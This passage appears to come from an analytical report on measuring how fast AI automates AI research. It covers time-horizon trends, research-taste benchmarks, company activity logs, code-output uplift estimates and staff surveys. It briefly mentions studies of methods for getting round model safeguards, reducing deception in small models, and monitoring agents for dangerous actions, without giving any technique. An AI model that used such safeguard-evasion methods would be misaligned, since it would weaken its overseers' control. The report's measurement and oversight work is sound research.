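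The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The AI Futures Model's forecast dates depend heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and some of the quick doublings in the past may have come from the choice of tasks.

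### METR's November 2026 update

The old suite was running out of hard tasks, even after METR (2026) raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on these, or more than three working days. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year.

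Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This is strong evidence that AI is close to automating the parts of research engineering that a computer can score. Everyday work inside companies looks harder for AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long when extrapolated from METR's chart as they are in OpenAI's internal data.

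The trend seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact, even when it rests on a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in these times and found:

- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- The confidence intervals around the horizons got 14% wider.
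- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since the people who succeed tend to be the faster ones.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even a 2.3-fold error is only 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would shift a forecast by just over four months. That's small compared with the uncertainty about which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true horizon is growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

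Longer tasks also take a lot of skilled work to calibrate. Four attempts at a 100-hour task take 400 hours, so 30 such tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six working years. If the trend continues, the best public models will reach a horizon of 100 hours in about seven months. By then many of the new tasks may be too easy to distinguish between leading models.

Long projects are also harder to score automatically, because much of the work is deciding what to do. METR has started to test this kind of judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score,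 but the amount of improvement is hard to express as a time horizon.

### How the AI Futures Model represents taste

The AI Futures Model assumes that each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. In the model, experiments by a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste are 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. The two researchers are 3.1 standard deviations apart, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53.

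Nobody has measured the 3.7 experimentally. The forecasters have survey answers from 12 people on how much the best researchers stand out, but they warn readers not to put much weight on them. They used the answers to check their assumption that each standard deviation is worth about the same. The gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top was 1.01 times that from the median to the top if the answers described the best of 1,000 researchers, or 0.95 times if they described the best of 100. Both ratios fit the assumption well, but they cover only the range of skill found among existing researchers.

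In a normal distribution, only one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the median. No human data could therefore support Kwa's example of a researcher nine standard deviations above it, with ideas 50 times as good. The forecasters reply that their model includes limits on taste, so the growth eventually slows, and that they mean the exponential as an approximation around the human range. But studies of people can't provide values for those limits either.

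Kwa also questions how the model combines the taste of a whole company. In the model, AIs replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average of the resulting group. But a few top researchers may set the direction for everyone else. If so, an AI with better taste than most of the staff but worse taste than those few would help less than the model assumes. The forecasters had considered a different way of combining taste but didn't get to it in time.

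AI taste rises by a constant amount with each doubling of effective compute, 0.41 standard deviations in the median forecast. Effective compute grows thirteenfold a year in METR's simple model, or 3.7 doublings, so AI taste would rise by about 1.5 standard deviations a year. At twice that pace, it would rise by about 3, enough to go from the level of a median researcher to nearly the 99.9th percentile in a year.

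After METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated research taste linearly at its recent pace. They projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. In the simulations that matched the observed speed-up, AI in September 2026 typically had the taste of a median researcher. They inferred this from the speed of progress. If they are right, current models should judge research proposals about as well as an ordinary researcher.

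### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their ratings.

The benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 of these proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and rated the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with ratings from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement.

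Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 models' results were indistinguishable from chance.

With 92 pairs, a model that could not predict the researchers' preferences would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 points. The best of 19 such models, tested independently, would be expected to score about 60%. The lowest actual score, about 41%, is also roughly what luck alone would produce. Fable 5 may have done better than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. But these tests used the same small set of proposals.

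The benchmark may measure agreement with ten particular researchers rather than judgement, since nobody ran the proposed experiments. Agreement among the researchers was only 53% before the discussions. After discussion, it rose to 68% for strongly confident ratings, and it was higher still when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a large gap in ratings.

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and the researchers are equally good at spotting it and make independent mistakes. If they agree 77% of the time, each would be right 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score only 87% on the benchmark, and a model that scored 60% would be right 64% of the time. But if the researchers share a mistaken preference, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and a model without that preference would lose points.

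Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about results, such as how well a technique generalises | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
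| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Experiments could settle the disagreements about expected results, but not those about what matters. Careful reading would have prevented many of the other disagreements. The researchers had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal for a four-month project.

The way the proposals were chosen may also have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.6 generated 80 candidates for each question, which were narrowed to three over repeated rounds of selection, partly by Opus 4.6 itself. If models have similar preferences, this selection removed much of the difference in quality that the tested models could have detected.

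Some of the models' mistakes look easy to fix. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points. So the low scores are good evidence that current models can't replace these researchers, but weak evidence that the models would choose worse experiments.

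### Predicting research results

Testing models against real outcomes avoids having to decide whose opinion counts, but the outcome has to reflect the skill being tested. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) asked models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor proxy for good taste. A paper can collect them because its authors are famous or its subject is popular.

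Experimental results are a better choice. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better on benchmarks. They took 1,585 test pairs from papers published after the model's training data ended. Here are the main scores, where guessing gives 50%:

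| Who predicted | Ideas | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a paper-search tool | All test pairs | 77% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a paper-search tool | Language processing only | 64.4% |
| Human experts | Language processing only | 48.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a paper-search tool | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

Training on about 6,000 earlier pairs made a weaker model a better predictor than the experts, while OpenAI's o3, a stronger model without that training, did no better than guessing. A leading developer has records of its own experiments, including unpublished failures. Training on them could suddenly improve an AI's judgement with little change in effective compute, which is a problem for any forecast that assumes taste improves smoothly.

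If experts do no better than chance, test designers can't use their scores as a scale for measuring AI. These experts may have had too little time, or the task may have been unusually hard because papers mostly contain ideas that worked. A useful test needs a wider range of proposals, on which good researchers reliably do better than beginners.

People can also misjudge ideas that nobody has tried. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an assigned idea from either a person or an AI. Reviewers had earlier rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. When reviewers saw the finished work, their ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

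Anthropic compared AI and human research ideas by their results. Its AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small models, such as deception. A method's score was the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the best result from many attempts reflects persistence as well as research taste, so an AI with poor taste could also do well if it had plenty of compute.

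### A test based on outcomes

A better test would start with about 1,000 proposed experiments from several companies and universities. It should include proposals that their authors would normally have dropped, because testing only promising ideas would hide much of the difference between good and bad judgement. None of the proposals or results should be public, so that no model can have seen the answers.

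People and AIs would read the same descriptions and background papers, then predict how much each experiment would improve a chosen measure, such as the compute needed to reach a given performance. The organisers would lock these predictions and run every experiment, including the unpopular ones. Each experiment would get the same compute and number of tuning attempts, and the same AI agent would write all the code. Otherwise a proposal might score higher because somebody spent more time on it. Repeating a sample of the runs would show how much of the difference between results is due to chance.

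If each experiment took 100 chip-hours, the whole set would occupy 1,000 chips for a little over four days. A leading developer could easily spare that much computing time. It should also run some of the experiments at ten or a hundred times the scale, because a researcher who predicts small results well may be bad at predicting which ideas work in large training runs.

The human panel might have 100 members, from new doctoral students to people who have led major projects, with each member's experience recorded. Each would rank 100 of the experiments. The spread of their scores would show how much one standard deviation of taste is worth, which currently has to be assumed in the AI Futures Model.

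Choosing from a fixed list can't capture all of taste, however. If predicted and actual gains follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A median researcher who orders 60% of pairs correctly has a ρ of about 0.31. If the average experiment brings no gain, the benefit from picking the most promising ones is proportional to ρ. Perfect foresight (ρ = 1) would therefore bring 1/0.31, or about 3.2, times the median researcher's benefit. That is less than the 3.7 in the AI Futures Model, and far less than Kwa's 50. A few enormous successes in the list would raise this limit, but most of a very large advantage would still have to come from proposing better experiments or learning more from each result.

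So the test needs another part, in which each person or AI gets the same starting model and enough compute for 20 experiments. They propose their own experiments and see each result before choosing the next, and the same AI agent runs everyone's experiments. The score is the total improvement to the model. Dividing a top researcher's score by a median researcher's would give a direct estimate of the 3.7. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also used one fixed task to compare models, though in that study people did the work with AI's help.

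### From repeated rounds to a yearly rate

Suppose the panel's median member orders 60% of pairs correctly, and one standard deviation of taste equals 4 percentage points. An AI that scores 57% is then 0.75 standard deviations below the median. If the best AI a year later scores 63%, it is 0.75 above, so AI taste has improved by 1.5 standard deviations. If effective compute doubled 3.7 times in that year, the gain is 0.41 standard deviations per doubling, the same as the AI Futures Project's median. If it doubled 7.4 times, the gain is only 0.2. A taste test therefore also needs a good measure of effective compute.

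With 100 experiments per person, each person's result has a standard error of about 3.4 points. This noise makes the panel look more varied than it is, so a true standard deviation of 4 points would appear to be 5.2. Without a correction, the organisers would underestimate the AI's yearly improvement by about a quarter.

The number of experiments determines how precisely the test can measure AI. The table gives approximate standard errors when the organisers hold a round every quarter with new experiments:

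| Experiments per round | Error in one AI score, percentage points | Error in yearly rate after one year, standard deviations | Error in yearly rate after two years, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that taste improves by 0.41 standard deviations per doubling of effective compute, or 1.5 a year at the historical pace. If it improved by about 1.9 a year, taste alone would cause acceleration. One year of rounds with 1,000 experiments couldn't reliably distinguish 1.5 from 1.9, though it could distinguish 1.5 from 3. Two years probably could distinguish 1.5 from 1.9, but the answer might come too late to help.

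Testing older models in the first round would avoid much of the wait. If six models released at regular intervals over the past 18 months all judged the same 1,000 experiments, their scores would give a yearly rate almost immediately, with a standard error of about 0.2. The experiments' results are new, so the latest models get no unfair advantage from their more recent training data.

Later rounds would still be necessary because taste can go out of date. One commenter on the AI Futures Model describes taste as rules of thumb that researchers build up from experiments and that become less useful as research moves into unfamiliar areas. Each round should therefore include some experiments from fields that barely existed a year earlier. If an AI does well on familiar subjects and badly on these, its overall score overstates how much it would help at the frontier.

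Once an AI outscores everyone on the panel, standard deviations are no longer a useful unit. The organisers can then compare successive AIs by the total improvement each gets from the same 20 experiments. If that improvement stopped growing while effective compute kept doubling, it would be the first direct evidence of a limit to how far taste can exceed the human range.

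## Activity records from inside AI companies

An AI that scores well on tests speeds up research only if researchers use it and the rest of their work keeps pace. AI companies can see whether this is happening, because nearly every prompt, code change and experiment leaves a log entry. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing summaries of these logs, and outsiders depend heavily on those summaries. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

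Some published figures measure inputs, such as a company's spending on running agents. Others measure activity, such as the number of experiments, and a few measure results, such as how capable the finished AI models are. Takeoff models require an estimate of how much results improve when inputs grow, and activity can rise a lot without much effect on results.

### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) values its researchers' use of agents at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

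If a tenth of the researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day. The more active half of the organisation accounts for over three-quarters of the total, so OpenAI's AI labour is spread very unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were using as much as $23,000 a day.

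*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* puts the increase at 56-fold, compared with 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. At the 56-fold rate, researchers' token output doubled about every five weeks. Emberson's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar pace for the dollar value of researchers' agent use.

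Research is certainly not speeding up that fast. Johnston and colleagues mention one reason for the gap, which is that OpenAI doesn't limit its employees' AI use and extra use is cheap. This makes the price of tokens a poor guide to the value of the work. Economists often infer value from what people pay, but a researcher who pays nothing can keep sending requests until the next one is barely worth the effort.

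OpenAI also measures agent use in time. Before June 2026 its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Whitfill and Wu's workforce equation adds AI labour to human labour, and forecasters could probably use these figures to estimate the AI part if they knew how much human labour an hour of agent time equals. OpenAI has 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff alone provide if an agent hour equals a full human hour, but only 1.3 times as much if it equals a tenth of one. An agent that watches a training run overnight logs many hours while doing very little, and monitoring runs is one of the uses that grew notably this year.

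### Experiments and delegated tasks

Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also rose through 2026, and in August the number was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly.

Growth in compute alone could explain quite a large rise in experiments per employee. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while its staff had been growing about 2.3-fold a year. At those rates, each employee would have enough compute to run about 1.7 times as many experiments of the same size after a year, without any help from AI. The experiments may also have become smaller, and a count that leaves out their size can't separate these explanations.

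Records of requests for human help are less obvious but easier to interpret. OpenAI researchers used to ask other teams for technical support in an internal channel, and the number of new posts there has fallen. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. Agents seem to have replaced some human labour here, which higher token use alone wouldn't show, though the time saved may be a small part of the total.

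OpenAI then used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The number of interventions matters less than the time they take. If steering a six-hour task takes ten minutes, each hour of the researcher's time produces 36 times as much work as before. If steering takes three hours, it produces only twice as much. OpenAI could make the same records much more useful by adding how many minutes of human attention each task needed, including the time spent writing the request and checking the result.

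Researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can keep the overall success rate flat. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task delegated in August may still be harder than one delegated in January.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) sorted the evidence into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs now include agent use relative to the cost of human labour, and how researchers allocate their time. Regular reports of this kind would supply the data on AI labour costs that Cunningham and colleagues couldn't find.

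The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and a capability index that OpenAI calls OpenAI ECI. The first two measure activity, since a company can produce more of both without producing a better model. The index comes closer to measuring results, but it also rises when OpenAI trains models with more compute, so analysts would have to subtract that effect before crediting the rest of the increase to research.

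The headline result from November in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) is that agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Udinmwen adds that they do so without human help. The best public models have a time horizon about nine times as long on METR's tasks. Those tasks come with clear instructions, while a researcher's request may depend on things only colleagues know. This is a further reason to be careful about extrapolating from test results to the automation of a company.

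The average also covers very uneven abilities. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (programming the software that runs finished models). If a project needs both kinds of work, its pace depends mostly on the inference coding. OpenAI similarly says that in research generally, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort and become the bottleneck.

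The success rates also give context for OpenAI's announcement in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can be very useful and still need help with more than half of its afternoon-length tasks. A takeoff model would have to count the human direction as labour that AI hasn't yet replaced.

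### Epoch's taxonomy of research work

A company's staff might spend a day "on infrastructure" that another company would call "running experiments". Even the word "researcher" is loose: at OpenAI it covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its computing systems. Epoch AI therefore developed a taxonomy of AI research work, modelled on O\*NET, a long-standing classification of jobs and their tasks. It has six phases:

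| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

In September, OpenAI used this taxonomy to classify the tokens its coding agents produced. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the output.

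Token counts are an especially poor measure of AI's contribution to planning. An agent may need a million tokens to build a data pipeline and only a few hundred to recommend abandoning the project. If the recommendation is right, it could save more work than the pipeline did. AI could therefore have a large influence on research decisions even if planning accounts for a tiny share of its tokens, although OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

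If several companies used the same categories, analysts could compare how much human time goes to each phase, how much of the work in that phase AI does, and how both change. If one company automated most of its coding a year before the others and then didn't speed up, that would be evidence that another phase is the bottleneck. The companies would also have to use the same unit, because human hours at one company can't be compared with agent tokens at another, even if both are recorded under "Build".

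### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. The measure of AI's share uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI does most tasks from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

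A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

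By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

This index looks like the count Kwa suggested, of how many tasks become automated each year, for estimating v, how quickly tasks become automatable. But it doesn't fit METR's simple model. If the AI-led share is the model's f, the share of research tasks that AI can do, then f rose from at most 1% to 26% in six months. Even with the steepest curve in Kwa's range, that rise requires effective compute to grow about 200-fold. At the usual thirteenfold a year, it would have grown 3.6-fold in that time.

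The AI-led share in Anthropic's index is evidently a different quantity from f in METR's model, because Kwa's range for f was 25% to 50% in January, when the index was presumably below 1%. AI can save people a lot of time on a task without leading it. Research tasks may still be becoming automatable much faster than METR's model assumes. In that model uplift is 1/(1−f), which gives 1.35 if f is the 26% that Claude leads and more than 10 if f is the 90% on which it at least collaborates, and neither is a reasonable estimate.

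To calculate uplift from automation levels, a company would have to measure how much human time each level saves. Suppose AI leads work that used to take 26% of people's time, and people now spend a tenth as long on it. AI collaborates on another 64%, and the remaining 10% takes as long as before. Uplift is about 2.2 if collaboration halves the human time, but about 1.6 if it saves only a fifth. The result depends heavily on the time saved through collaboration, and the index contains no information about that.

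The growth of the index could also be misleading if the mix of work changes. If a company does 100 tasks without AI and then adds 35 that are only worth doing because an agent can lead them, AI leads 26% of the tasks, but people have as much work as before. Statisticians who track prices handle a similar problem by following a fixed basket of goods. Anthropic could track a fixed set of tasks from before it had capable agents, alongside a set that changes with the work.

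People should also relabel a sample of the tasks, because two Claude models may misjudge AI's role in the same direction, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. Johnston and colleagues ran a simpler check on a different classifier, which sorted OpenAI's employees by how they used Codex. They compared its labels with job titles and found over 90% agreement for both engineers and sales staff. Automation levels need a more demanding check, because job titles don't show how much of the work AI led.

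### How Anthropic divides its compute

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The company's first snapshot covers the week of 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%. Anthropic warns that the safety share doesn't measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

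The 12% may cover only the compute for running AI researchers, which a takeoff model would count as labour, or it may also include compute for the experiments they direct, which the model would count as experiment compute. Anthropic should publish the two amounts separately, because the split would help estimate σ.

With σ at 1, a company whose research labour was all AI would spend a constant share of its research compute on running it. The share would be a third if labour has a third of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI. Suppose AI labour then needs only a tenth as much compute per unit of work. The company gains by raising that share if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1 it already has plenty of labour and gains by moving chips to experiments. A few years of data on this split could therefore help settle whether labour and compute are substitutes. The data would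 be most useful after AI has taken over most of the research, because until then growth in AI labour's share of compute mainly reflects AI replacing people.

### From eightfold code output to researcher uplift

The most widely discussed activity record is older. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa tried to work out how much this sped up the researchers.

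Suppose researchers spent a share s of their time on coding before they had AI, and the rest on everything else. In the Cobb-Douglas version, research output is

Y = (code)^s · (other work)^(1−s)

In this version, the best way for researchers to divide their time doesn't change when coding gets faster, so they do as much other work as before. If code output rises by a factor of M, uplift is M^s. With s = 0.5 and M = 8, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

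The obvious objection is that code may be a poor substitute for thinking or for reading results, which would make extra code worth much less. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a CES function. Here σ describes how easily coding can replace other research work, and g is how many times more code a researcher writes per hour:

U = [s · g^(σ−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic reported M, so Kwa could choose a value of σ and solve the two equations for g and the uplift, U. The last column applies the same equations to a twentyfold rise in code output:

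| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift at 8 times the code | Uplift at 20 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 7.2 |

At eightfold output, uplift barely depends on σ because two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time away from coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding far faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output.

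The cancellation is a coincidence that depends on M being close to 8. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of uplift is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. At 20 times the code, the same range of σ gives uplifts from 3.4 to 7.2. Code output rose from 5.8 to 8 times the old level in one quarter, and at that rate it would pass 20 times in early 2027. Kwa's method would then need data on how researchers divide their time to determine which row of the table applies.

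The eightfold figure also rules out very low values of σ. If every piece of other work needed a fixed amount of code, researchers who could code instantly would have twice as much time for other work, so they could at most double their output of code and other work. At σ = 0.3 an eightfold increase is possible only if people code 114 times as fast and spend just 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible.

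The share of time researchers used to spend coding affects uplift much more than σ does. Kwa sets this share at one half, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable, and recommends varying it in a more thorough analysis. If code output rises eightfold, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3. Uplift falls below 2 if coding took less than a third of researchers' time. Anthropic could probably narrow this range using old calendars and code histories.

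### Verbose and barely useful code

All these figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than code where mistakes matter. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66 in the plausible cases.

AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In an early-2025 METR experiment, ten open-source developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the useful code, which lowers uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

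Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it has more than tripled since. The newer models don't seem much more verbose than the older ones. But Kwa concedes that researchers who code very quickly may stop reading what the AI writes, which could make the code more bloated.

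Researchers also write things they would not have bothered with before. At METR, Kwa has seen people diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo the project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If half of the code is worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, eight units of code are worth only 4.4, which gives an uplift of 2.1. If the code is also 1.83 times as verbose, uplift falls to about 1.55, the same as Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic. The CES formula already accounts for falling returns to extra code, so applying both discounts in full may understate uplift.

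Other details could change the result in either direction. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months as an active contributor, so the average would fall if many salespeople tried coding once. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

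Even the share of code that AI writes is hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* implies that people write the other 20%. If total output were eight times what it used to be, that 20% would be 1.6 times as much as contributors used to write in total. People are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did before they had agents, so the 80% figure probably misses some AI-written code.

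With Greenblatt's exponent and the same experiment compute, an uplift of 2.83 makes software progress about 1.77 times as fast. That is compatible with Anthropic's April statement that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress.

### Records worth adding

Activity records can't show what the same researchers would have achieved without AI. They also contain little about ideas that researchers considered and dropped, although rejecting bad ideas is a large part of research taste. Companies could keep better records without much new equipment. For example, Anthropic already analyses more than a billion of its agents' decisions a month to monitor for dangerous actions, 凤凰网 reports.

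The time from an idea to its result would be one of the most useful additions, with the steps recorded separately. Here is a made-up example in days:

| Step | Before agents | With agents | With agents and a longer queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Waiting for chips | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Running the experiment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Analysing the result | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8 | 5.75 | 7.75 |

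Agents make coding eight times as fast but the whole cycle only 1.4 times as fast. If researchers then submit more experiments than the chips can handle, the queue grows and most of the gain disappears. People can work on several experiments at once, so results per month may still rise. But an idea that depends on the previous result has to wait for it, however many agents are available.

The queue would also help show whether compute or labour is scarce. If experiments wait three days for chips, the company is short of compute, and more AI researchers would mostly make the queue longer. If chips sit idle until somebody submits an experiment, the company is short of labour. Companies should record waiting time by priority and experiment size, because small tests may start within minutes while experiments near the scale of a frontier model wait for weeks.

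Interpreting the number of experiments requires knowing the compute used per experiment. Suppose a researcher goes from 10 experiments a month to 30 while compute per experiment falls by two-thirds, so total experiment compute stays the same. The researcher may have learned to get the same information from smaller tests, which would mean that labour can partly replace compute. Or AI agents may be producing many small tests of little value.

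The fraction of ideas that developers adopt would help decide between these explanations. If a team runs 100 experiments a month and adopts 5 changes, and later runs 300 and adopts 9, experiments have tripled but adopted changes have risen only 1.8-fold. The lower success rate could mean that AI proposes weaker ideas or that the easy improvements are running out. Developers should therefore record an estimate of how much training or inference compute each adopted change saves at a fixed level of performance. Stockfish's developers already keep a similar record for chess.

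The same log could record whether a person or an AI proposed each idea, with this hidden from whoever decides which ideas to test. Companies would then see whether AI proposals become more likely to succeed with each new model. They should also run small experiments on a random sample of rejected ideas, so that the results aren't limited to ideas that somebody already liked. If the log includes exact dates, analysts could compare the months before and after a sudden change in resources, such as OpenAI's restrictions on training in July and August 2026.

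## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Researchers can at least estimate what they would have achieved without AI, which logs don't record. They can also say what slows them down and what they would do with more compute or colleagues. Surveys are cheap, can cover models a company hasn't released, and don't require anybody to stop using AI. METR (2026) found that more and more developers don't want to do half of their work without AI, so that last advantage is growing.

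The weakness of surveys is that people are bad at estimating how AI affects their productivity. Participants in an early 2025 METR trial overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points.

### What Anthropic's staff have reported

Anthropic has published results from several surveys of its own staff, and an informal figure has circulated since:

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
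|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Own productivity gain | 1.5 times |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Own productivity gain | Median about 2, mean above 3 |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Own productivity gain | Mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
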